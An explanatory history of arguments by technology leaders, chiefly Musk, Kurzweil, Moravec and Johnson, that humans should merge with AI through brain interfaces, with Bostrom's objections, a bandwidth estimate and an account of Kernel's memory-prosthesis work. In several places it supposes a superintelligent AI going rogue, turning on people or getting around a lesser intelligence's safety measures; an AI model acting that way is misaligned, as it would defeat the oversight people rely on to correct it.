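# The return of human–AI merger optimism among technology leaders, 2016 to 2025

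## What merging with AI meant before 2016

Human–AI merger, or "the merge", is the idea that people could join their minds with artificial intelligence. The term is used loosely. In its mildest sense, someone who relies on a phone or a chatbot all day has already begun to merge. In stronger senses, it means linking a brain to a computer with an implant, or running a person's whole mind as software (an "uploaded" mind). The idea was more than half a century old by 2016, when a small group of technology leaders began to give it new urgency. Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued, in different ways, that people should merge with AI or expect to be left behind.

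### Superintelligence, alignment and brain interfaces

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans across virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays. An AI system that outdid the best people at science, strategy and persuasion would come close.

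Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. The problem arises because intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* presents Bostrom's reasoning as a chain of theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a system with any given abilities could have almost any final goal. A very capable system with the wrong goals could therefore come into conflict with people and win.

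A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Noninvasive devices work from outside the skull, for example through electrodes on the scalp. Implanted devices sit on or in the brain, closer to the neurons, but require surgery. A device that reads signals might let a paralyzed person move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, sends current into the brain. Much of the later debate is about bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and machine each second.

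### From Licklider to Kurzweil

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva lives and feeds inside the tree, so that neither species can survive without the other. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would couple about as tightly. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that some 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. A computer could take over that work, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. This partnership required no implant, and the obstacles he listed were in computer engineering, such as time-sharing, memory, programming languages and better input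 and output equipment.

Licklider did not expect even this mildest version of merger to last forever. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980, so he estimated that there might be five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen could be ten or five hundred. He expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they always would.

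In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He meant "progeny" warmly. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec considered the displacement of humans both inevitable and desirable, and the publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) presents intelligent machines as "children of our minds" who will share our goals and values.

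Merger came into this picture as a way for living people to avoid missing the fun. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, admitted that the prospect of being "grandly upstaged" by machines was disappointing, and he went through the ways out. Genetic engineering would still leave people made of protein and thinking with slow neurons. Moving a brain into a robot body would fix the body and leave the brain's limited intelligence where it was. What remained was to get the mind out of the brain, and he described how a robot surgeon might do it:

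- The surgeon scans the top few millimeters of brain tissue and writes a program that models them.
- The patient, who is awake, presses a button that temporarily lets the program stand in for the tissue, and checks that nothing feels different.
- If the match is good, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer.

At the end of the surgery Moravec imagined, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. Patients can then think a thousand times faster, copy themselves, and swap memories with other people. Moravec readily conceded that the usual ideas of life, death and identity would eventually stop applying.

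His later work is less carefree. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagined most people living in comfortable retirement on taxes from robot industries, with laws built into the robot corporations' motivations to keep them obedient. Anyone who wanted to go beyond broad human limits would have to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth, because he judged freely growing superintelligence too dangerous to have around. He wrote that, "depending on your point of view", humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

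Science fiction supplied the most durable name for the hardware. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of books in the Culture, an interstellar society where machines do all the work and people can back up their minds (SelfAwarePatterns, 2026). Some of its citizens have a "neural lace", which The Daily Critic's notebook (2017) described as a brain–machine interface that is implanted when a person is young and then grows. Musk later borrowed the term for the implant he wanted to build, which is a bit awkward because nobody in the Culture needs a lace to stay employable.

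In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted a "Singularity", a point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He described it as the culmination of a merger between human biology and human technology, and wrote that there would be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". In the questions and answers that accompanied the book, he set the year at 2045, and he returned to his dates in a 2024 sequel. He expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, to travel through the brain's capillaries, put people into virtual reality from inside the nervous system, connect brains to one another over the internet and add to human intelligence.

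Kurzweil held that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year while biological intelligence stays essentially fixed, and he expected the nonbiological part of people's minds to predominate in the 2030s. If the two parts of a merged mind started out equal, ten years of doubling would leave the biological part with about a thousandth of the total. Kurzweil was comfortable with that because he defined humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations, a definition under which the result is still human.

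Kurzweil had less to say about what would happen if the AI turned out hostile. Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, he said it would have to be a more intelligent AI, and when his questioner pointed out the regress, he referred readers to his book. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard sharply criticized the book's answer in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005). He quoted Kurzweil's claim that AI would sit inside human bodies and brains and so "will reflect our values because it will be us", and asked, "But which of us?" Hibbard also noted Kurzweil's view that no purely technical strategy could contain a hostile AI, since a greater intelligence would always get around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it did not want to get around them, which is roughly the aim of alignment research.

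### A minority enthusiasm

Merger still had few prominent advocates by the early 2010s, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes partly from the advocates themselves. Kurzweil complained in 2005 that "almost everyone I meet has a linear view of the future" and that many scientists and engineers suffered from "scientist's pessimism". The press tended to treat the forecast as one man's vision, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was a dangerous book.

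There were decent reasons for the lack of interest. AI had gone through a boom and bust in the 1980s, and Kurzweil still had to answer the charge that the field had disappointed everyone. Brain interfaces were medical devices or laboratory experiments, and implanted recording electrodes often failed within weeks or months. The kind of nanobots he needed did not exist. The people who worried most about superintelligence saw the machine's goals as the problem, so they were mainly trying to design it safely. *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an overview archived in 2013, describes such proposals, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for AI that is "friendly" by construction.

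### Bostrom's doubts about brain interfaces

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the most influential book on the risks of advanced AI in this period, considered five possible routes to superintelligence: AI, the emulation of whole brains in software, biological improvement of human intelligence, brain interfaces, and better networks and organizations. Bostrom thought brain interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, copied out the main passages of his argument.

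Bostrom began with the medical risks of brain implants, which include infection, bleeding, cognitive decline and electrodes shifting out of place. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, color naming and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom also expected raising a healthy person's abilities to be much harder than therapy. A therapeutic implant can stand in for a severed nerve or a damaged retina, while an enhancing implant has to make a working brain substantially more intelligent, and do it better than a desktop computer could.

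The human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. As Bostrom put it, nobody needs to plug a cable into their brain to use the internet. An implant that delivered more data would not make a person think or learn much faster, because the rest of the brain would still have to make sense of it. Removing that bottleneck would require upgrading almost the entire brain, and a device that can do the work of almost an entire brain is already a human-level AI. The same AI could run in a metal box, which would make the surgery pointless.

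He was also skeptical of sending thoughts directly from one brain to another. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary from October 2014, explains that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format in which to "download" them.

Some people had hoped for the opposite. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) considered it wasteful to read a screen through artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex when a machine could skip the sensory processing. But his example assumes that much of the brain is already artificial, and Bostrom says that in that case the question has become one about AI.

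The better objection is that people's output is much slower than their input. The retina's 10 million bits per second all flow inward, while a different commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, replying to the copied passages, put the outgoing channel (speech, typing) at only a few bits per second. An interface that read intentions directly might help a lot there. This seems right, and Bostrom's retina argument doesn't address it, but his bottleneck remains because someone who can send thoughts faster still has to have the thoughts first. The same commenter also expected a transitional period in which computers could emulate some parts of a brain and not others, so that a hybrid would beat either alone, but accepted that the eventual result would be a fully or mostly machine intelligence.

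Bostrom's argument is only about whether interfaces would produce superintelligence and whether healthy people would soon use them widely. Someone could accept every step of it and still believe that an implant would leave people better off once superintelligence arrived by another route.

### Solution, hedge and succession

People who recommend merging with AI can be making any of three claims. The claims differ in what a speaker must believe for the recommendation to make sense.

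Merger as solution is the claim that AI is dangerous because its interests are separate from ours and conflict with them, and that merging with it would remove the conflict by ending the separation. Saying that merged people would be smarter or better prepared is not enough, and the term doesn't apply if the speaker thinks the merged system would still need somebody to align it. An invented example is "Once the AI is part of us it can't turn on us, because there's no longer anyone on the other side." Kurzweil's remark that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us" is close to a pure case.

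Someone who supports merger as a hedge has to claim less: that AI may go badly, that nobody can realistically stop it, and that merging with it improves the odds without solving the problem. A hypothetical supporter might say, "I'd rather nobody built this, but somebody will, and I like our chances better with an implant than without one." The LessWrong commenter who raised the point about outgoing bandwidth held a version of this view in 2014. The commenter preferred friendly AI but suggested that brain interfaces "could perhaps be a sensible backup plan" if progress on friendly AI was slow and other threats loomed.

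Merger as succession is the claim that humanity in its present form will give way to merged or digital descendants, and that this is acceptable or good. This definition excludes people who expect that future but dread it, and people who would welcome it but don't expect it. An invented example is "Our descendants will mostly be software, and I'm as proud of them as I would be of any grandchildren." Moravec's view clearly fits the definition.

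Licklider fits none of these. He wanted computers to take over routine work such as plotting graphs, and he named no danger that symbiosis would remove or reduce. He conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, but partly, by his own account, to avoid an argument with other AI enthusiasts.

A speaker can hold several of the claims at once. Kurzweil offered merger as a solution, but he also looked forward to minds in which the biological part had become negligible, which sounds a lot like succession. He would probably object to "give way", since he counts the result as human. A person can also combine hedge and succession by fearing a hostile AI and wanting an implant as insurance, while being happy for their great-grandchildren to be digital. Solution and hedge are harder to combine, because a hedge by definition leaves the problem unsolved. A speaker can still hold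 both by applying them to different kinds of merger, with an implant as the hedge for the next decade and an uploaded mind as the eventual solution.

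## 2016 to 2018: Musk's case for Neuralink

Musk embraced the idea of merging humans with AI after failing, by his own account, to talk anyone out of building advanced AI. In August 2014 he tweeted that the technology was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and a few months later he told students at MIT that it was "our biggest existential threat". Both warnings appear in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016). In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban asked him whether he would ever join the effort to build superintelligence. "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it," Musk replied. Urban remarked that making something smarter than yourself looked like a basic Darwinian error. Musk predicted that humanity would win the Darwin Award, a joke prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool. Urban described the exchange two years later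 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*.

Musk still helped to start an AI laboratory, OpenAI, which launched as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) listed Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the investor Peter Thiel among its backers. In the launch statement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Musk later told Urban that since his warnings had made no difference, he would have to help develop AI "in a way that's good". His plan for brain implants is close to a literal reading of the phrase about individual wills.

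### The house cat

On June 1, 2016, Musk spoke at the Code Conference, an annual technology event in California. According to The Journal, he said that if AI improved at any rate at all, people would fall far behind it, and that in the benign scenario they would become something like its house cat.

Musk's remedy was to add a digital third layer to the brain. He describes the existing two as the limbic system, a set of older structures behind emotion and appetite, and the cortex, the outer part that plans and reasons. The digital layer could work with those two as smoothly as they work with each other. He said this idea "seems maybe the best". Digital Trends and the South China Morning Post both quote that phrase but differ on the rest of the sentence. He was vague about the surgery, but said it wouldn't have to involve "chopping your skull off" and that a device might reach the neurons through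 the veins and arteries.

Musk also argued that people had already merged with machines in a mild sense. Their email, social media and phones made up a partial digital version of themselves, so "we're already a cyborg". He thought the connection was too slow, especially from person to machine. On this view, an implant would only speed up a connection people already have. But phones had not made Musk any less worried about AI, so if the mild kind of merger has already happened, whatever protection merger offers must come from the extra bandwidth.

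It isn't obvious from these remarks what Musk wanted the layer to protect people from. The Reuters report in Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) presented neural laces as something people would need to keep up with "godlike" computers. Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, a fan-made compilation, has him saying that with a high-bandwidth link to your digital self "you're no longer a house cat". A house cat has low status but is safe, and none of these statements is about an AI attacking people.

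He also talked about dangerous AI that evening. According to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, he wanted to spread AI power widely and link it "to everyone's will". Everyone would have an AI agent, so that if one person tried to do something terrible, the others could overcome them. This proposal didn't involve the brain, but he joined the two ideas over the following year.

At the conference, Musk said of the neural lace, "If somebody doesn't do it, then I think I should do it," but he stopped short of announcing a company.

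### The company and Urban's account

Musk founded Neuralink later in 2016, and its existence became public in March 2017. On April 20 Urban published an illustrated explanation of more than 36,000 words, after interviewing Musk at length and meeting the whole founding team. Urban openly admires Musk, and he paraphrases a few steps of the argument. Still, he quotes Musk so extensively that the essay is probably the best record of what Musk thought he was doing.

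Musk told Urban that he had met more than 1,000 people to assemble the team. Urban lists seven members besides Musk, the chief executive. Paul Merolla had led the design of a brain-inspired chip at IBM. Vanessa Tolosa worked on materials that the body tolerates, and Tim Hanson was an engineer who had taught himself microfabrication. DJ Seo had designed "neural dust", tiny ultrasound sensors that a surgeon would sprinkle through the cortex. Max Hodak had worked in a brain-interface laboratory at Duke University. The neuroscientists Flip Sabes and Tim Gardner gave up tenured positions to join.

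The company's goal was a "whole-brain interface", which would let essentially all of a person's neurons communicate with the outside world. Its business was medical devices, and Musk expected the first to reach the market in about four years and help people with severe brain injuries, such as those caused by strokes or cancer. Fortune (2017) highlighted this timeline the next day, along with Musk's promise of "consensual telepathy" between people with implants. According to Urban, medical products would pay for work toward the larger goal, much as commercial launches pay for new rockets at SpaceX. Someone could therefore be enthusiastic about Neuralink's first product without accepting any of the argument about AI.

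### The argument step by step

The argument that Wait But Why sets out runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can stop AI. Musk had tried to sound the alarm "for quite a while" and concluded that it was having no effect. Urban adds that economic competition pushes humanity to build whatever creates value, as fast as possible.
2. AI will surpass human intelligence by a wide margin. Musk's main evidence was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. It had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and about a year later, as Musk told it, it was beating the fifty best players every time. He expected AI to win at video games with many more possible moves next, and eventually at "reality".
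3. Something may then go wrong that people cannot reverse. Either a small group monopolizes AI or the AI itself "goes rogue". Musk said that this might not happen, but that it could.
4. An AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them. If AIs are all separate and vastly more intelligent, Musk asked, how could anyone ensure that their goals don't run against human interests?
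5. Low bandwidth keeps the AI separate. People would be too slow to talk to, and the AI would "just go by itself".
6. High bandwidth would make the AI a third layer of the self. It would then have the same relationship to the cortex as the cortex has to the limbic system. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," Musk said.
7. Everyone who wanted this extension could have one. Billions of human–AI pairs would make decisions about the future collectively, and no single one could do much harm because the others would hold it in check.

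The part about pairs restraining one another is Urban's wording, though it follows naturally from what Musk had said about AI agents at the Code Conference. The rest is mostly Musk's words.

Many people who worried about AI in 2017 would have accepted the first three steps of Musk's argument. His distinctive claim was that AI is dangerous because it is separate from humans, and that bandwidth determines how separate it is. Bostrom and most alignment researchers thought the danger came from the AI's goals. Musk agreed, but thought a close enough connection between humans and AI would solve that problem.

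Musk's argument depends mostly on the comparison with the cortex. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that people imagine the thinking part of them is in charge, but the cortex spends most of its computing power trying to make the limbic system happy. If that's right, everyone already has a more intelligent system that works for a less intelligent one. The two get along well enough that Musk said he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either. People would like a similar arrangement with a superintelligence. From 2017 onward, critics questioned whether a fast connection would be enough to produce it.

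Urban had trouble with the idea that the AI would be part of the person. In his example, someone whose AI solves a problem would say "I got it", just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" without mentioning the limbic system. This made sense to him one night, but he lost it again the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend, and he kept imagining an AI that talked to him. He ended up somewhere between believing Musk and taking his word for it. This is a difficulty for the argument, since an AI that talks inside someone's head, however fast, is still separate from that person.

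### How OpenAI fitted in

In September 2016, before Neuralink was public, Musk told Altman in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016) that the best outcome he could think of was one in which no company or small group controlled advanced AI. He said this was why he, Altman and the rest of the team had created OpenAI. Musk added that spreading the technology needed to go together with "solving the high bandwidth interface to the cortex", and Altman remarked that humans are "so slow".

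At this point Musk mainly feared what people would do with AI. He told Altman that he did not expect an AI to develop a will of its own "right off the bat". He worried more that someone would use a powerful AI badly, or that a dictator or an intelligence agency would steal one from its developers. In 2017 he told Urban that Superman's powers would not be a problem if everyone came from Krypton, but would be if only one person had them and that person had Hitler's personality.

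Urban explained that OpenAI would prevent this by publishing its discoveries, so that thousands of groups would be close to building a powerful AI by the time the first one succeeded. He admitted that this would also help malicious groups, which he called a serious concern. Borrowing from Lincoln, he wrote that OpenAI would make AI "by the people" and "for the people". Neuralink was supposed to make it "of the people" by keeping it an extension of its users.

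Each project addresses a problem the other leaves unsolved. If everyone has an AI agent but no implant, an agent far more intelligent than its owner might stop acting for its owner. If people have implants but one company owns all the AI, they have merged with that company's product. Musk therefore needed both projects to succeed at about the same time. He was still describing Neuralink this way in November 2018. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he told the makers of a television documentary series that its aim was a "democratization of intelligence". He didn't want governments and large corporations to hold a monopoly on intelligence "in a purely digital form".

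### An estimate of the bandwidth

Musk compared the connection between people and their devices to a tiny straw. It is possible to estimate roughly how tiny.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The following estimate is illustrative, not measured. It assumes that people type 30 words a minute with their thumbs and 60 with ten fingers, that they speak 150 words a minute, and that a word has six characters including the space. It also assumes that each character carries about 1 bit, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, and no letter helped predict the next, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. The last column uses that figure as an upper limit.

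| Estimated output | Words per minute | Characters per second | Bits per second (1 bit per character) | Bits per second (4.75 bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb typing | 30 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Ten-finger typing | 60 | 6 | 6 | 29 |
| Speech | 150 | 15 | 15 | 71 |

These numbers support Musk's complaint that output "has gone backwards" since people moved from keyboards to phones. They also support the LessWrong commenter's 2014 estimate that human output is a few bits per second. But under these assumptions, someone who types with their thumbs could send information five times as fast by talking to the phone.

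Musk wanted an improvement of "many orders of magnitude". Ten thousand times the rate of thumb typing would be 30,000 bits per second, and it's unclear what a person would send at that rate. Wait But Why includes a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that shows human thinking at 30 bits per second. If that is right, an implant that transmitted every thought would be ten times as fast as thumbs and only twice as fast as speech. The comparison is loose, since Cerf may have been measuring something different. With the upper-limit figure for speech, 71 bits per second, people would be speaking more than twice as fast as they think.

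Musk would probably answer that words leave out most of what is in a person's head. He told Urban that the brain has to compress its concepts into speech and the listener has to decompress them, losing a lot on the way. His example was a bouquet, which he could picture clearly but would need many words to describe even approximately. This is a fair point, since a small photograph of a bouquet might take up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and at 15 bits per second conveying it in speech would take almost 15 hours. But people can already send the photograph, as Musk pointed out to Rogan. The gain from an implant would be largest for things that exist only in someone's head, such as a dream or a half-finished design, and nobody knows whether those contain nearly as much detail as a photograph.

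### "Directionally correct"

Urban raised a related doubt, telling Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, people would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk agreed, but said that a connection orders of magnitude faster would still make things better. Unprompted, he added, "Does it solve all problems? No. But is it directionally correct? Yes." He then asked why anyone would choose a different direction, although alignment researchers could have suggested one.

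"Directionally correct" is a modest claim, and it fits the rest of Musk's argument because he treated integration as a matter of degree. The faster the communication, the more integrated a person would be with their AI. So an interface that fell far short of a third layer of the self might still give some protection. That depends on whether protection increases smoothly with integration. If an AI has to be fully part of someone before it stops being a threat to them, partial integration may achieve nothing.

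Musk told Tim Urban of Wait But Why that "we don't want to develop digital superintelligence too far before" a merged interface is possible. When Urban asked why he had chosen brain interfaces over genetics, Musk replied that a human takes twenty years to grow up and that "we just don't have that amount of time."

Musk forecast that people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on when regulators approved it and how well the devices worked in disabled patients. Others Urban consulted were more cautious. The novelist Ramez Naam, who writes about brain interfaces, thought it might take 50 years before people began to get them for reasons other than disability, and said he hoped he was wrong. In MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, the reply to Musk's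 timeline was that "it's not going to happen".

According to Urban's essay, the best devices in human brains in 2017 had a couple of hundred electrodes and could record about 500 neurons at once. The Neuralink team told him that recording a million could change the world, and he had also heard that 100,000 would be enough for many very useful devices. The essay cited research by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, which found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had been doubling every 7.4 years. At that rate, the number would grow from 500 to about 1,300 in ten years. If it doubled every 18 months, as the number of transistors on a chip did, it would reach about 50,000 in the same period.

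So even with progress as fast as the computer industry's, Musk's forecast period would have ended before anyone had a device on the scale his team was discussing. The forecast could still be defended in two ways. Neuralink might have been expecting a sudden jump in progress, and finding one was more or less the company's purpose. Or "usable by people with no disability" might have meant something much simpler than a whole-brain interface, but such a device probably wouldn't have made anyone's AI feel like part of them.

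Recording neurons was only one of the obstacles. Musk thought that implantation would need an automated machine, similar to those used in laser eye surgery, because there are too few neurosurgeons and they charge too much. The brain reacts to implants as foreign objects and eventually covers them in scar tissue. The device would have to be wireless and last for decades, and a million electrodes built with the technology of the time would have been the size of a baseball. Sabes was less worried about scientists' limited understanding of the brain. He told Urban that reading its signals is an engineering problem, and engineers could make progress on it without first explaining how the brain works.

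### "If you can't beat it, join it"

By the time Musk talked to Rogan on September 7, 2018, he had largely given up on slowing AI down. He said it worried him less than it used to, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. He had raised the danger with President Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors. He had proposed that the government first form a committee to try to understand the technology, and make rules only later. "Nobody listened," he said. He pointed out that car manufacturers had fought off seat belt rules for more than a decade, and said ten years would be too long to wait once AI became dangerous.

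Musk told Rogan that the outcome might be terrible or great, but "One thing is for sure, we will not control it." Rogan asked whether people would merge with the technology or be replaced by it. Musk answered that merging was probably the best scenario for people, and added, "If you can't beat it, join it" (also quoted in HotHardware's *Musk Says To Control AI Humans Need To Merge With It*). He said this was the purpose of Neuralink "from a long term existential standpoint."

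Musk's argument had hardly changed since 2017. The AI would be a third layer, with enough bandwidth that it would not "de facto separate" from the person. Anyone who wanted superhuman cognition could have it, and he dismissed concerns about the cost by saying that people would earn far more afterward. If billions of people did this, the future would be "the sum of human will". This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Rogan minutes earlier, that people would certainly not control AI. Perhaps he meant that people couldn't control AI from outside but could still steer it by being part of it. On that reading, joining AI is an alternative to beating it. He may also just have been speaking loosely in a long, informal interview.

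Two months later he told Axios that humans might be pushed into small corners of the world, as they had done to other primates, and that they would have to merge with machines to avoid it. Neuralink by then had about 85 engineers. Musk thought the interface was "probably on the order of a decade" away, about as far off as he had estimated a year and a half earlier. He considered a delay of roughly the same length fatal in the case of regulation. He could reply that Neuralink had already started, while regulators usually wait for a disaster, but his timeline still left little room for delay.

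### Which claim Musk was making

The best evidence that Musk saw merger as a solution comes from his September 2016 interview with Altman. He said that if people merged with AI through a high-bandwidth link, and anyone who wanted the link could have it, "then we solve the control problem as well". There would be no need to worry about an "evil dictator AI", he said, "because we are the AI, collectively". Kurzweil had presented merger as a solution in nearly the same form, and the fourth, fifth and sixth steps of the 2017 argument also take this form.

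Yet Musk hedged even in 2016. He introduced the scenario as "the best of the available alternatives" and said that somebody else might come up with a better one. He stressed that he was only trying to predict, not advocating it. He had just been talking about dictators and thieves, so by the "control problem" he may have largely meant the problem of which people control AI, a narrower question than whether anyone can.

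Musk's later remarks lean further toward a hedge. In 2017 he volunteered that the interface would not solve all problems. In June 2016 he didn't love the idea of people becoming like house cats to AI and wanted to avoid it, but by April 2017 he was telling Urban, "A house cat's a good outcome, by the way." In 2018 he recommended joining AI because he had failed to slow it down and didn't expect anyone to beat it, which matches the definition of a hedge almost exactly.

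The two claims are compatible if the solution is a finished merger and the hedge is the attempt to build one. Musk seems to have thought that a finished merger, with enough bandwidth and billions of users, would solve the problem, but he did not claim that Neuralink would get there, or get there in time. In these years he was recommending the attempt, so "hedge" better describes his position overall, with a solution as the best case. He conceded to Urban that merger wouldn't fully protect anyone, so to refute him a critic has to show that it wouldn't improve the odds, or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

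There is less evidence that Musk was a believer in succession, though he sometimes sounded like one. He told Rogan that humanity was "the biological bootloader for AI" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) and that people would eventually make up a very small percentage of all intelligence. He also expected that someone whose body died could probably upload into a new one. But these were predictions, and he didn't seem pleased about the first two. He hoped a faster interface would let people "hang on to human machine symbiosis through the long term", and thought most would choose to keep their biological selves.

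## 2016 to 2025: Kernel and the startups meant to keep humans competitive

Bryan Johnson announced his brain-interface company, Kernel, in August 2016, seven months before Neuralink became public. He had sold his payments company, Braintree, for $800 million in 2013, then spent six months asking about 200 people with audacious projects how they decided what to work on. He concluded that almost everyone was neglecting the brain. The Washington Post's story about the launch, which also ran in the Daily Herald as *Putting a computer in your brain is no longer science fiction*, described a chip for people with neurological damage from strokes, Alzheimer's disease or concussions. Johnson, who called human intelligence "landlocked" in relation to AI, wanted the chip to raise intelligence and memory in the longer term so that people could keep up with machines.

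Johnson wanted to expand what he called "HI", for human intelligence. On its website that September, Kernel described a future in which natural and artificial intelligence collaborate and humans "maintain and expand our authorial power", presumably meaning that people still decide what happens. In October Johnson committed $100 million to the company. His announcement, copied in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Kernel’s Quest to Enhance Human Intelligence*, called the opportunity "time sensitive". In a passage that Futurism's *Hacking Intelligence* quoted, he also complained that screens, keyboards and voice commands limit people's ability "to co-evolve with silicon-based machines". Musk had the same complaint about bandwidth, but Johnson did not claim that a faster connection would make AI safe.

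### Berger's memory prosthesis

Kernel's first product was supposed to come from Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California who had been working on an artificial aid to memory for more than two decades. Johnson cold-called him in October 2015. They met later that month and talked for four hours, and by the end of the day Johnson had offered to fund a joint venture. Berger became Kernel's chief science officer.

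The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that helps to turn passing experience into lasting memories. Signals cross it from a region called CA3 to a region called CA1, which sends them on to other parts of the brain. If an injury or disease breaks the connection, CA1 no longer gets the input it needs. Berger's device bridges the gap in three steps:

- Electrodes record the firing of neurons in CA3.
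- A chip predicts how healthy CA1 neurons would have fired in response.
- A second set of electrodes stimulates CA1 in the predicted pattern.

*Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, explains that the chip's model converts incoming spikes into an estimated voltage for each output neuron. The model adds the after-effect of that neuron's own recent spikes and some random noise, then produces a new spike whenever the total crosses a threshold. The chip can do this without information about a memory's content. Ordinary deep brain stimulation is much cruder. It typically delivers a stereotyped train of pulses, according to *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, whereas Berger's device is designed to reproduce the brain's own code.

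Berger's chip worked well in rats. In one experiment, researchers chemically disabled the connection between CA3 and CA1, then tested whether the rats could remember an item through a delay and pick a different one. The rats succeeded less than half the time without the device and more than 90 percent of the time with it. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a 2013 study, stimulation patterns taken from trained rats improved the memory of untrained ones. Berger's chips also improved recall in monkeys.

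The first human results came out in March 2018, after Kernel had moved on to other work. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 percent over baseline. The pilot was small, with 15 patients according to Live Science's *Military-Funded Study Successfully Tests 'Prosthetic Memory' Brain Implants*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it. The agency's *Progress in Quest to Develop a Human Memory Prosthesis* (2018) gives the purpose as restoring normal memory to military personnel with brain injuries or illness. The rat device had replaced a broken connection, but in the human volunteers the stimulation only supplemented normal activity, as TerraDaily's *Progress in quest to develop a human memory prosthesis* (2018) noted.

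A later test, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), gave more mixed results. It involved 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The researchers derived a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories of picture, such as animals and tools, and applied it while the patient looked at a picture from that category. Later they tested whether the patient could tell those pictures from new ones. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one.

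The half of these patients who had intact memory gained very little. Nearly all the improvement was in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This fits Bostrom's view that enhancement would be much harder than therapy. The researchers reported that their stimulation codes had low accuracy, and better codes might help more people. But *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, still describes memory devices as "largely exploratory".

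### A new plan after six months

Kernel dropped the memory implant within about six months. In February 2017, Johnson announced in *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces* (2017) that the company would buy the clinical program of Kendall Research Systems, an MIT spinoff whose engineers had been quietly developing high-bandwidth interfaces for human use. Kernel's first priority became a general-purpose interface that could safely capture far more data from the brain. Johnson thought neurology had advanced through "independent shots", each testing a single clinical hypothesis, and he wanted a platform that would let researchers study many diseases faster.

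The post doesn't mention Berger, the hippocampus or the race with AI. Johnson listed possible benefits for people with Parkinson's disease, depression and paralysis, and mentioned learning, memory and imagination only at the end. Neurotech Reports' *Building Better Brains* (2017) compared Kernel to the early Google, which had seemed more interested in collecting data and building platforms than in releasing products quickly.

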